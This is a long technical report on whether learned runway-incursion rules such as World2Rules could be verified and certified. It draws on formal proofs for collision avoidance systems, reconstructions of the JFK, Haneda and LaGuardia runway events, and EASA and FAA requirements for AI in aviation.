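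Most of these properties concern a single decision. Showing that an aircraft avoids a collision also requires modelling how it moves after each decision and what the network then advises. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have proved such properties for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on ACAS X. Such proofs can be difficult even for tiny networks. The slides *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describe a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, for which the solver proved safety in only 21,400 of 185,000 critical regions. Failure to prove a region safe does not mean that a collision would occur there.

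A "safety net" combines a network with part of the original table. If the current situation falls inside a stored region, the system uses the table's entry, and otherwise it uses the network's output. This can guarantee agreement with the table where it matters, but it would also preserve any error in the table. For example, a perfect copy of the table that Jeannin and colleagues examined would still produce an advisory for the climbing pilot to level off into the intruder's path.

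### What the proofs assume

| Check | Pilots | Sensors | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Safety Monitor | Not modelled, since the study checks the alarm and not the response | Every position is accurate and arrives on time | Two aircraft move between neighbouring cells |
| ACAS X safe regions | Comply within a stated delay and with a minimum acceleration | Exact positions and speeds | Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed |
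| Single-decision ACAS Xu properties | Not modelled | The five inputs are taken as given | Not modelled |

The most restrictive assumptions for ACAS X are about motion, because an intruder with its own collision avoidance system may also climb or descend. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices. The assumption about sensors matters more for the runway monitor. Siminiceanu and Ciardo note that lost or faulty position data could seriously affect the alarm, but they left this problem for later work.

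### What a learned runway rule would need

The World2Rules theorem shows only that the rules fit the accepted examples. To check a rule the way researchers checked the runway monitor or ACAS X, one would have to add a model of movement, a property that does not come from the training data, and a limit on grounding errors.

The printed rule about an agent crossing in front of a landing aircraft is one example. Suppose the hold line is 175 feet from the runway's edge, and a truck crosses it at 20 feet per second while an aircraft is landing. The truck reaches the runway 8.75 seconds later. The property to check might be that the alarm sounds at least five seconds before then. If the system updates once a second, the alarm may start up to a second late, which leaves at least 7.75 seconds, so the property holds.

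This conclusion depends on the truck's speed. At 30 feet per second, the truck reaches the runway in 5.8 seconds, and after a one-second delay only 4.8 seconds remain. The model of movement must therefore include a maximum speed. With these distances, that maximum could be no higher than about 29 feet per second, or 17 knots.

The five seconds must come from a source other than the incident reports, such as a standard or measurements of how quickly drivers stop. *Formal verification of a machine learning tool for runway configuration assistance*, by Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam, takes a similar approach to a program that suggests which runways an airport should use. It checks the program's suggestions against predefined safety regulations under different wind conditions. Because the regulations were not learned from the training data, the check could reveal a bad practice that the program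 had picked up from that data.

Grounding errors reduce the warning time further. If the measured position lags the truck by up to 40 feet, the system may notice the crossing two seconds later, which leaves 5.75 seconds. A 55-foot error leaves exactly five seconds, and a larger one violates the property. An engineer could compare the 55-foot limit with the accuracy of the airport's tracking system.

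No such calculation is possible if a vision-language model decides whether the truck is crossing, because its mistakes aren't measured in feet. It may label a truck in the middle of the runway as holding short. Formally verifying the model isn't realistic either, because *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons, so a team would have to rely on testing. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one dangerous crossing in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 independent test cases with no misses. Real incursions are too rare to supply them, so most would have to be simulated, and the result would depend on how closely the simulations resembled real crossings.

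The geofences in Patrikar's prototype would make a proof much easier. They define a crossing by a boundary on a map, so the seconds of warning lost to a position error can be calculated directly. World2Rules could still use neural models to learn the rules from reports and images, while the monitor applied those rules using geofences and measured positions.

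## JFK 2023 and Haneda 2024: what a runway alert needs in order to work

Wang and colleagues introduce World2Rules with a near-collision at New York's JFK airport in January 2023 and a fatal collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024. In both events, someone broke a runway rule, and the controllers already had software that monitored the runway. At JFK, the software raised an alert and the controller stopped a take-off, but at Haneda nobody responded to the warning it displayed. In a third case, at New York's LaGuardia airport in March 2026, the software gave no warning before a landing jet hit a fire truck.

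### The hand-written rules already in use

JFK and LaGuardia both have ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), which combines ground radar with signals from transponders, radio devices that identify an aircraft or vehicle. It tracks each aircraft and vehicle and shows them on a map in the control tower. It also predicts the paths of aircraft that are landing or taking off, and of vehicles on the runways. If it predicts a conflict, a voice announces it in the tower, and text on the display names the runway, the aircraft and the type of conflict. Controllers with ASDE-X therefore already get a short version of the kind of explanation that Lindahl presents as an advantage of World2Rules.

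The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the JFK incident. NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024) describes the alert logic only in outline, but it gives exact conditions for a related system, the runway entrance lights. These are red lights in the pavement where a taxiway meets a runway, and they use the ASDE-X tracks. For a departing aircraft, with speed in knots and acceleration in metres per second squared, the conditions amount to two clauses:

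```
red_lights(R) :- departing(A, R), speed(A) >= 29.9, acceleration(A) >= 1.20.
red_lights(R) :- departing(A, R), speed(A) >= 49.9.
```

When an aircraft is coming in to land, the lights turn red at every equipped crossing along the runway. At each crossing, they go out two or three seconds before the landing aircraft reaches it, so that controllers can send the next aircraft across without delay.

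World2Rules could not have learned either clause, because its vocabulary has no terms for speed or acceleration. Engineers need those quantities to keep the lights off when an aircraft is only taxiing along the runway. The clauses also mention only the aircraft on the runway, so the lights work even if the system has no information about what is waiting to cross.

### JFK, 13 January 2023

An American Airlines Boeing 777 was supposed to turn right onto taxiway K, cross runway 31L and continue to the start of runway 4L. The captain missed the turn while he and the first officer were checking their take-off figures. He instead turned onto taxiway J, which crosses runway 4L, where a Delta Boeing 737 was about to take off. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from flight recorders and position broadcasts.

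| Time | American 777 | Delta 737 | Warnings and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:44:15 | Passes taxiway K | Receives take-off clearance | |
| 20:44:30 | Turns onto taxiway J | Starts its take-off roll | |
| 20:44:40 | Nose crosses the hold line at 11 knots | 3,900 feet from the crossing, at 47 knots | Entrance lights turn red |
| 20:44:42 | | | ASDE-X announces "runway occupied" |
| 20:44:47 | | | Controller cancels the take-off |
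| 20:44:50 | Nose enters the runway | 2,700 feet from the crossing, at 94 knots | |
| 20:44:51 | | Closes its throttles | Controller repeats the call |
| 20:44:53 | Nose crosses the centre line | 2,300 feet from the crossing, at its top speed of 105 knots | |
| 20:45:02 | Clear of the runway | 1,000 feet from the 777, at 49 knots | |

The Delta 737 stopped 500 feet short of the crossing, and the NTSB concludes that the alert probably prevented a collision. If the 737 had kept accelerating at the same rate, a rough calculation has it reaching the crossing at about 20:45:03, at around 155 knots, about one second after the 777 left the runway. The 777 might have taken longer to leave if its captain had not added power when he saw the red lights.

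A learned rule would have needed two facts, `takeoff_runway` for the 737 and `cross_runway` for the 777. The first became true at 20:44:30 and the second at 20:44:40, so with perfect facts the rule could have alerted about two seconds before ASDE-X.

Real position data would have used up those two seconds. The 777 broadcasts the position of its GPS antenna, which is 46 feet behind the nose. At 11 knots, a geofence that tests this point registers the crossing 2.5 seconds late. The NTSB says these broadcasts are accurate to about 65 feet, which could add 3.5 seconds. It gives the ASDE-X position an uncertainty of 20 feet, or about one second.

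If the alert had come four seconds later and everyone had responded as before, the 737 would have peaked at about 124 knots, 1,500 feet from the crossing. With the braking it actually used, it would have needed about 2,500 feet to stop. The 777 would have been gone by then, but an aircraft that had stopped on the runway would still have been in the way.

The entrance lights came on too late for the American crew to stop before the line. At its recorded acceleration, the 737 would have passed 30 knots three or four seconds before the lights turned red, so the first clause seems to have been satisfied by then. Perhaps the system needs a few seconds to estimate acceleration. Three and a half seconds before the lights turned red, the 777 was still about 65 feet short of the line. The FAA found that the lights had worked within their normal criteria, which the NTSB asked the FAA to re-examine.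 A much lower speed threshold would give more warning, but taxiing aircraft would also trigger the lights, and crews who often see red lights for no reason may stop trusting them.

The tower controller could reach only one of the two crews, because the American pilots had not yet switched to the tower's frequency. The ground controller could have called them, but saw the 777 crossing and decided not to, because a call might have made it stop on the runway. Even when an alert is correct, a rule that concludes only `collision(A, B)` therefore does not identify which aircraft should act.

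### Haneda, 2 January 2024

At Haneda, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed on runway 34R and struck a Japan Coast Guard turboprop that had stopped there. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. All 379 on the airliner escaped, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024).

The Coast Guard aircraft was taking relief supplies to Niigata after the Noto Peninsula earthquake. The tower told the crew to taxi to the holding point on taxiway C5, but they took this as permission to enter the runway. The stop bar, a row of red lights that holds aircraft at the line, was out of service. The controllers did not see the aircraft enter. The A350's crew did not see it until just before the collision (The Japan Times, 2025).

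Haneda's runway occupancy monitor displayed a warning, but the controllers did not notice or respond to it, according to an Airways article about the Board's second progress report. The article says the Coast Guard aircraft had been stationary for about 40 seconds before the collision. Travel Radar, an aviation news site, says the alert went unnoticed for over a minute. Both figures could be right if the warning appeared while the aircraft was still taxiing onto the runway.

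Even 40 seconds was plenty of time. At 140 knots, the A350 would have been about 1.6 nautical miles away. If the controller had responded within five seconds, as the JFK controller did, the A350's crew would have had about 35 seconds to break off the landing.

One of the three rules printed in the World2Rules paper covers exactly this situation, in which an aircraft is landing on a runway where another is holding. Both facts were available from position data. A monitor using that rule would have given the same controllers much the same warning as the existing monitor did, so the problem at Haneda was not a lack of better rules.

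The rule might even have made the warning easier to ignore, because it also flags aircraft that controllers have told to line up and wait. The Coast Guard aircraft would have looked like another of these. No controller had told it to enter the runway, but the rule couldn't take this into account because its inputs don't include controllers' instructions.

The form of the warning probably mattered too. At JFK, a voice called out "runway occupied", which a controller can hear while looking elsewhere. Airways mentions only a displayed warning at Haneda, and AVweb's *Human Error Blamed For Fatal Haneda Airport Collision* attributes the controllers' failure to distractions. ABC News' *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety* reports that the panel called for a new runway alert system in June 2024.

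The Board published its interim report on the accident in December 2024 and its second progress report later, but it does not appear to have published a final report.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

The LaGuardia collision is the clearest recent case of a runway safety system failing to give an alert. An Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck that was crossing runway 4 with the controller's permission, and both pilots died. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the events almost second by second. The final report should follow 12 to 24 months after the accident, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026).

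| Time | Jet | Fire truck | Warnings and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 5 miles out | | Controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Stopped, 460 feet from the runway | Entrance lights turn red |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet from the crossing | | Controller clears the truck to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 3,700 feet from the crossing | Starts moving | Truck's crew repeats the clearance |
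| 23:37:12 | 2,550 feet from the crossing, 30 feet up | About 400 feet from the runway | Controller tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:17 | Touches down | Past the hold line, at 24 mph | |
| 23:37:20 | Starts braking | Just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph | Controller repeats the call |
| 23:37:21 | | | Entrance lights go out |
| 23:37:24 | Collision, at about 90 knots | | |

The truck was one of seven vehicles responding to another aircraft's emergency, and none of them had a transponder. ASDE-X had to rely on radar, which detected a cluster of targets that kept merging and separating. It displayed two targets instead of seven and could not build a reliable track for any of the vehicles, so it predicted no conflict. AviationPros' *Port Authority Fire Truck in Fatal LaGuardia Airport Crash* reports that a replay of the ASDE-X data showed no vehicle crossing the runway.

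A learned rule running on the same data would have failed in the same way. The rule about crossing in front of a landing aircraft needed `landing_runway` for the jet and `cross_runway` for the truck. Under the closed world assumption, a truck without a track is treated as not crossing, so the rule would not have triggered an alert, even though it is correct. Training data could have the same problem, since some of the agents of unknown type in Amelia's recordings may be radar targets that split and merged like those at LaGuardia.

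Even with transponders, the learned rule would have raised its alert too late, because its second fact, `cross_runway`, did not become true soon enough. If `cross_runway` starts at the hold line, the alert would have come at about 23:37:17, five seconds after the controller first told the truck to stop. The truck passed the line at about 35 feet per second. In the earlier example of a crossing truck, the five-second margin fell to zero at 29 feet per second.

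ASDE-X predicts movements, so with good tracks it might have sounded an alert sooner. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The truck's crew got a usable warning at 23:37:12. The truck was moving at about 10 knots and had about 400 feet in which to stop. Assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 0.5 *g*, it needed only 26. But the controller had just been talking to another aircraft, and the firefighter operating the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's call sign, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. By the second call, the truck needed about 99 feet under the same assumptions, nearly all the distance left. A heavy truck on a wet surface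 would probably need more.

The entrance lights worked as designed because they depended only on the jet's track. They were red for 30 seconds and stayed red throughout the truck's approach, until it had almost reached the edge of the runway. The crew had the controller's permission to cross, but the NTSB has not yet explained why they drove past the lights. The truck also had a tablet that could sound an alert when it approached a runway. The crew already knew they were approaching one, and the alert could not have warned them that a collision was coming.

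One of the two controllers was coordinating the emergency response, so the other was giving instructions on two radio frequencies. The FAA later found that two other controllers had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). In its preliminary report, the NTSB described a staff of two as consistent with the schedule for that shift.

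### Instructions that exist only in speech

Wang and colleagues describe the 2023 JFK incident as a failure to follow the rule to cross the correct runway. Their predicates cannot express this rule because none records which runway the controller told an aircraft to cross, so the learned rules can flag only the resulting conflict with the 737.

A monitor given the instructions could have raised an alert earlier. The 777 passed taxiway K, where it should have turned, 27 seconds before ASDE-X sounded. An alert then might have been premature, since the ground controller saw the aircraft swing left and thought it was starting a wide right turn onto K. But by 20:44:30 the 777 was turning onto the wrong taxiway, and the 737 had only just begun to roll. An alert then would have come 12 seconds before the one from ASDE-X.

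To do this, a speech recogniser would have to turn radio calls into facts and keep them for as long as they apply. At JFK, the 777 reached taxiway J more than four minutes after the controller had told its crew to cross 31L at taxiway K. Calls can also get lost. At LaGuardia, another transmission obscured the fire trucks' first call.

To catch errors like the one at JFK in 2023, a monitor has to compare the instruction with the aircraft's movement. Checking only that crews repeat instructions correctly would not have helped, because the American crew repeated theirs correctly and then crossed the wrong runway. The Air Canada crew in the JFK near miss of March 2026 also acknowledged their instruction and then did not follow it. Lindahl does not mention an automatic alert in that case, and without an investigation report it is unclear whether ASDE-X sounded.

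At LaGuardia, the jet and the truck followed their instructions, but the instructions conflicted. The controller cleared the jet to land on runway 4 and, two minutes later, cleared the truck to cross it. A monitor that recognised the second clearance immediately could have sounded an alert at 23:37:04. If the controller had responded in five seconds, as at JFK, he would have told the truck to stop at 23:37:09, about three seconds before he did. By then the truck would have been moving for only two seconds.

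However, a rule that flags every crossing clearance given after a landing clearance would cause many needless alerts, so the rule would also need the jet's distance or time to the crossing. This is easy to add in the example because ASDE-X was tracking the jet throughout. A learner would also need examples of clearances that caused no trouble, which Amelia cannot supply.

### Getting the warning to the crew

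At JFK, the Delta crew closed the throttles nine seconds after the alert, and the controller's response took five of those seconds. Even a quick response can be too late for one of the aircraft. In another incident the NTSB investigated, ASDE-X detected a conflict between an American Airlines jet taking off and a smaller aircraft landing on another runway. Four seconds later, the controller cancelled the take-off and told the smaller aircraft's crew to go around, but they replied that they had already landed.

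Sending the alert straight to the cockpit would save those seconds. It would also have reached the American crew at JFK, who could not hear the tower. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require such alerts in new and existing airliners. It had asked for direct warnings to crews in 2000, and in 2024 it classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. But a false alert can do more harm in the cockpit than in the tower, because a crew that abandons a take-off at high speed may run off the end of the runway.

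Cockpit alerts matter most at airports without ASDE-X. According to Fortune (2026), 35 US airports have it, and only 20 have runway status lights. The FAA has stopped installing ASDE-X at more airports because it considers the system too expensive. Equipment also varies among the airports that have ASDE-X. In May 2025 the FAA recommended transponders for emergency vehicles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*, but LaGuardia's trucks still had none ten months later. Fortune reported in April that the airport's emergency vehicles had since received them.

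In February 2023, three weeks after the JFK incident, a FedEx jet was approaching a runway in Austin, Texas, in dense fog while a Southwest jet was taking off from it. Austin had no ASDE-X, and the controller could not see the Southwest jet. The FedEx crew realised it was there and broke off the landing, but the two aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of each other. A learned rule running in the tower would have had no surface track for the Southwest jet. A rule running in the FedEx cockpit could have used the Southwest jet's broadcast position, if that jet was equipped to send it.

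## What European regulators would ask of a learned rule

Correct rules would not have been enough at Haneda or LaGuardia, so an authority approving a learned runway alert must also examine the tracks that feed it and the people who receive its warnings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still drafting requirements for AI in such systems, but a developer who wanted to install the 15 rules of World2Rules in a European control tower could already work out much of what EASA would ask.

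### Where the proposals stand

EASA published its first proposed AI regulation for aviation on 10 November 2025. It sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA drafted it in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not answered them as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, it was expected in 2026, but EASA's paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities did not list it among the agency's recent work (EASA, 2026).

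An alert in a control tower depends on that second proposal. EASA plans to amend several regulations, including those on air traffic management, ground equipment and aerodromes, and at least one of these would cover the alert. The alert would also have to meet the ordinary specifications for ground equipment, on which EASA held a separate consultation from December 2025 to March 2026.

EASA explains its thinking in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from 2024, covers only machine learning, although it notes that some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The concept papers aren't binding,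 but by 2023 EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. So the developer of a cockpit alert, at least, might not have to wait for the final regulation.

### Symbolic AI or ordinary rules?

*World2Rules* produces explicit if-then rules, which software has used for decades. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes how EASA distinguishes traditional rule-based programs from logic- and knowledge-based systems, which it also calls symbolic AI. People write every rule of a traditional program into its code and can trace every result back to that code. A logic- and knowledge-based system instead uses a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge, and EASA wants new forms of oversight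 for such systems.

The learned rules fit neither description well. Anyone can trace an alert to the clause that caused it, as in a traditional program, but no person wrote the clause. The programmer also decides whether to use a reasoning engine. The rules could run in Prolog, which is one, or each clause could be translated into an `if` statement that gives the same results. It would be odd if the amount of oversight depended on that choice.

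The rules are even harder to classify because they were learned. Popper fits EASA's definition of machine learning because it improves with more examples, but its output is a knowledge base. If a vision-language model also supplies the facts while the alert is running, the whole system combines the two approaches, which EASA calls hybrid AI. The paper's scope includes both hybrid AI and large language models.

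It is probably possible to check every behaviour of the 15 rules alone, although EASA's main reason for a new approach is that learning or reasoning systems have too many possible inputs for such a check. Seven of the ten predicates describe agents, and six of those also refer to a runway, so two agents and two runways give 26 facts that can be true or false. Three more facts describe how the runways relate to each other, assuming those relations work in both directions. The 29 facts have 2²⁹, or about 537 million, possible combinations, and a program that tested a million per second would finish in about nine minutes. The result would hold for an airport of any size unless one of the unprinted rules involves a third agent or runway.

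Such a run would list everything the rules do, but someone still has to define the correct behaviour. For symbolic AI, EASA looks at whether the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and at evidence that the system copes with new situations. The learned rules have known weaknesses in correctness and completeness, since they flag ordinary successive arrivals and miss some unsafe cases.

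### The same rules at different levels

EASA also sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. A Level 0 system has no direct user and no link to a decision. At Level 1, the AI helps a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person keeps control and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person is standing by at a distance or absent. The levels depend on what people do with the output, so one rule set could fall under any of them. The table applies the sub-levels in the blog post's summary to invented uses.

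| Use of the rules | Who decides | Probable level |
|---|---|---|
| Counting conflicts in old recordings for annual statistics | No operational decision | 0 |
| Announcing "runway occupied" in the tower | Controller | 1A, sharper perception |
| Announcing it and proposing to cancel the take-off | Controller | 1B, help with a decision |
| Switching on a row of stop lights that the controller can switch off | System, under supervision | 2A, cooperation |
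| Stopping a driverless vehicle while a remote supervisor waits for a call | System | 3A |
| Stopping it with no supervisor | System | 3B |

An alert like the one at JFK would be Level 1A. It would stay at that level if it went straight to the cockpit, since the pilots would still decide, but the consequences of a false alarm would change. EASA deals with consequences separately, through an assurance level that reflects how much harm a failure could do. A higher assurance level requires more evidence. The developer would have to assess both missed alerts and false ones.

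Proposed Issue 03 also contains an idea that could favour runway alerts. If an AI system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, a board at EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures. An airport with no surface surveillance would have to buy it before using the learned rules, because they need tracks. The fair comparison would then be with the hand-written alerts that come with such equipment, rather than with the controller's current lack of any automatic warning.

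### Declaring where the rules work

When engineers cannot trace a system's behaviour to written requirements, EASA proposes that the developer instead declare the conditions the system can handle and show that it performs properly within them. The operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in finer detail for the AI component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), with contributors from the German Aerospace Center, introduces a tabular language for writing both domains, because developers have no further guidance on how to define them.

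The earlier example of a truck crossing a runway suggests what such a table would have to contain. The hold line was 175 feet from the runway, the system updated once a second, and the alert had to sound at least five seconds before the truck reached the runway. If *v* is the truck's speed in feet per second and *e* the lag in its measured position in feet, the truck must take at least six seconds to cover the remaining distance:

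(175 − e) / v ≥ 6, or e + 6v ≤ 175

The limits on truck speed and error depend on each other. The system can tolerate an error of up to 55 feet when the truck moves at 20 feet per second, 25 feet when it moves at 25, and 1 foot when it moves at 29. A table that listed "up to 29 feet per second" and "up to 55 feet of error" in separate rows would wrongly suggest that the system can handle both at once.

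The LaGuardia fire truck crossed the hold line at about 35 feet per second, too fast to satisfy the condition even with perfect tracking. A developer would have to either exclude fast-moving emergency vehicles or predict where they are going and start the alert before they reach the hold line.

Excluding a situation protects people only if the system can recognise it. At LaGuardia, ASDE-X had no reliable tracks for the emergency vehicles, but its radar did detect something. A monitor could check for radar returns near a runway that belong to no reliable track, and alert the controller that the system can no longer give complete warnings. This would not require changing the rules, but the developer would have to design and test the check.

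### Questions about the training data

EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data, and whether the data are representative. For World2Rules, an assessor would probably start with the discarded pairs. If each rejected report were logged with the reason, a controller could look for real incidents among the rejected reports.

The data set is small enough for people to check completely. If each of the 300 reports yields three facts and a reviewer needs two minutes per fact, the work takes 30 hours. Checking a sample is quicker but gives a weaker result. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen facts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the facts are wrong. That still allows up to eight errors in 900 facts, and one misread scene can exclude an entire class of reports.

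Representativeness is harder to fix, because the reports come from a US source and the routine traffic from 42 US airports, while the proposed tower is in Europe. Runway geometry works the same way everywhere, but controllers' procedures and airport layouts differ. The developer would need at least European routine traffic to test the rules on, and preferably European incident reports.

### From requirement to rule

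Engineers who certify ordinary aviation software must trace each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. With World2Rules, the rule exists before anyone has written a requirement for it. Engineers could rewrite each clause as a requirement, such as "The system shall alert when one aircraft is landing on a runway and another is holding on it", and link the two. Every test would pass, but the tests would not show whether the alert is right.

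The requirement must come from another source, such as the controllers' procedures or a hazard analysis. The FAA's order can substitute here for its European equivalent. The printed rule about an aircraft holding on a runway also flags waits that the order permits, so the developer would have to change the rule or justify the extra alerts.

The rule about the extended area is harder to justify. Two aircraft do not breach anything merely by being on the same approach, so no requirement calls for an alert on that fact alone. In ordinary software, engineers can keep a function that no higher requirement calls for, but they must record it as a derived requirement and assess its effect on safety. For this rule, that assessment would probably lead them to delete it.

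Tracing in the opposite direction, from each requirement to the rules that implement it, can reveal what the learner missed. For example, none of the three printed rules covers take-offs. If none of the other 12 does either, tracing can reveal the gap before an incident occurs. This depends on having a complete list of requirements, and incomplete requirements are a problem for all software.

### Explaining an alert and keeping it up to date

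EASA asks for different explanations for different people. A controller with seconds to act needs the runway and the aircraft, not a list of predicates. An investigator needs to know which clause fired, which facts made it fire, and which measurements each fact came from. The learned rules make the clause and the facts easy to identify. The measurements are easy to trace if the system uses geofences, but not if it uses a vision-language model.

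EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. That question matters because the controllers at Haneda had a warning on their display and did not respond to it. The developer would have to test the alert in a simulator on controllers who were also handling an emergency and two radio frequencies, as the LaGuardia controller was. Testing an attentive controller with a single conflict would produce good response times but reveal little about how controllers respond on a night shift.

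Before the alert goes live, it could run in what Proposed Issue 03 calls shadow operations, with its outputs recorded but not shown to anyone. Supporting the earlier target of 26 false alarms per million takes about 115,000 routine cases, which is seven weeks of traffic at an airport as busy as Chicago O'Hare, with one output per take-off or landing. Shadow operations are much less useful for measuring missed alerts, because at average US rates O'Hare would have a Category A or B incursion only about once in eight years.

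The rules are frozen once the alert is in service, but the airport may later build a taxiway or move a hold line, and the authority may change the separation standards. A tower could run the rules on its own traffic every month, as IMPRESS did with cleared Atlantic flights. A sudden rise in alerts that controllers dismiss would suggest that a rule or a geofence needs attention. As with the Atlantic flights, this evidence would rarely expose a rule that is too lenient.

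The size of a change matters for renewed approval. When an engineer adds one clause, the others work as before, so the assessor can focus on the new alerts. But running World2Rules again on a larger set of reports may return different rules throughout and prune one that worked, so the developer would have to repeat most of the assessment.

### Could frozen rules count as ordinary software?

A developer could try to avoid the AI requirements by learning the rules offline, having controllers review them, freezing them and submitting the result as a conventional program.

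The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. A tower system would follow a closely related standard for ground equipment, DO-278A. DO-178C requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. At the highest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The printed rule about crossing has two conditions, so it needs three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with only one condition false. The other two printed rules have three conditions each and need four tests each, so 11 tests would cover all three rules.

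A supplement from the same year, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof, provided that the method never declares a false property true and that they justify their assumptions. Proofs about small logical rules are easy compared with those for ACAS X. But both documents take the requirements as given and deal with whether the software meets them. The three rules as printed would pass all 11 tests, even though one of the rules flags ordinary arrivals.

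There is a good case for the ordinary route. EASA worries about learned systems mainly because people cannot trace or fully test their behaviour, but people can trace and fully test these rules. EASA also holds that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Popper and the language model would be tools of this kind, and their output is 15 short clauses. ACAS X is a partial precedent. An optimisation program produced its table of instructions, which has far too many entries for anyone to read. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists a May 2023 proposal to introduce ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in European airspace.

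ACAS X is an imperfect precedent for World2Rules. An assessor can examine the model of movement and the penalties that the ACAS X optimiser used, but World2Rules has only examples, with no statement of what its rules are for.

"Fully and independently verifies" is also a demanding standard. A controller who reads 15 rules can judge whether each one makes sense, but the list doesn't show which rules the learner failed to find. Readers also miss errors in rules that look plausible, as the experts on the FAROAS project did. Reviewers would do better to write their own list of dangerous situations before seeing the learned rules, and then compare the two.

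One of the AI Act's recitals excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. People who merely approve a list of learned clauses have hardly defined the rules alone. The claim that a system's rules come solely from people is much stronger if experts derive the requirements independently, using the learned clauses only as suggestions, and programmers write the code from those requirements. The learner would then only remind experts of something they had forgotten. That may be useful, but in the test by Wang and colleagues the learned rules did worse than the hand-written ones, though the people who wrote the latter could see the answers.

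If a vision-language model supplies the facts in the tower, freezing the clauses does not make that model easier to test, and the complete alert would still be a hybrid AI system. The ordinary route is therefore defensible only for a version that uses measured positions and geofences and whose requirements do not come from the learned rules.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard on machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. In 2024, EASA said the standard was still being developed and planned to use it to help work out how applicants could comply. It would suit the neural models that read reports and images better than the clauses, which have no trained weights.

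The FAA took part in the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal, according to Halldale. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that both agencies are trying to adapt existing certification principles to AI instead of replacing them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is not a regulation, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Frozen rules would count as learned AI, which is easier to assure, but they would still be treated as AI. The FAA also runs US air traffic control and chooses the equipment for its towers, so an American developer would need the agency to buy a tower alert and to certify a cockpit alert.
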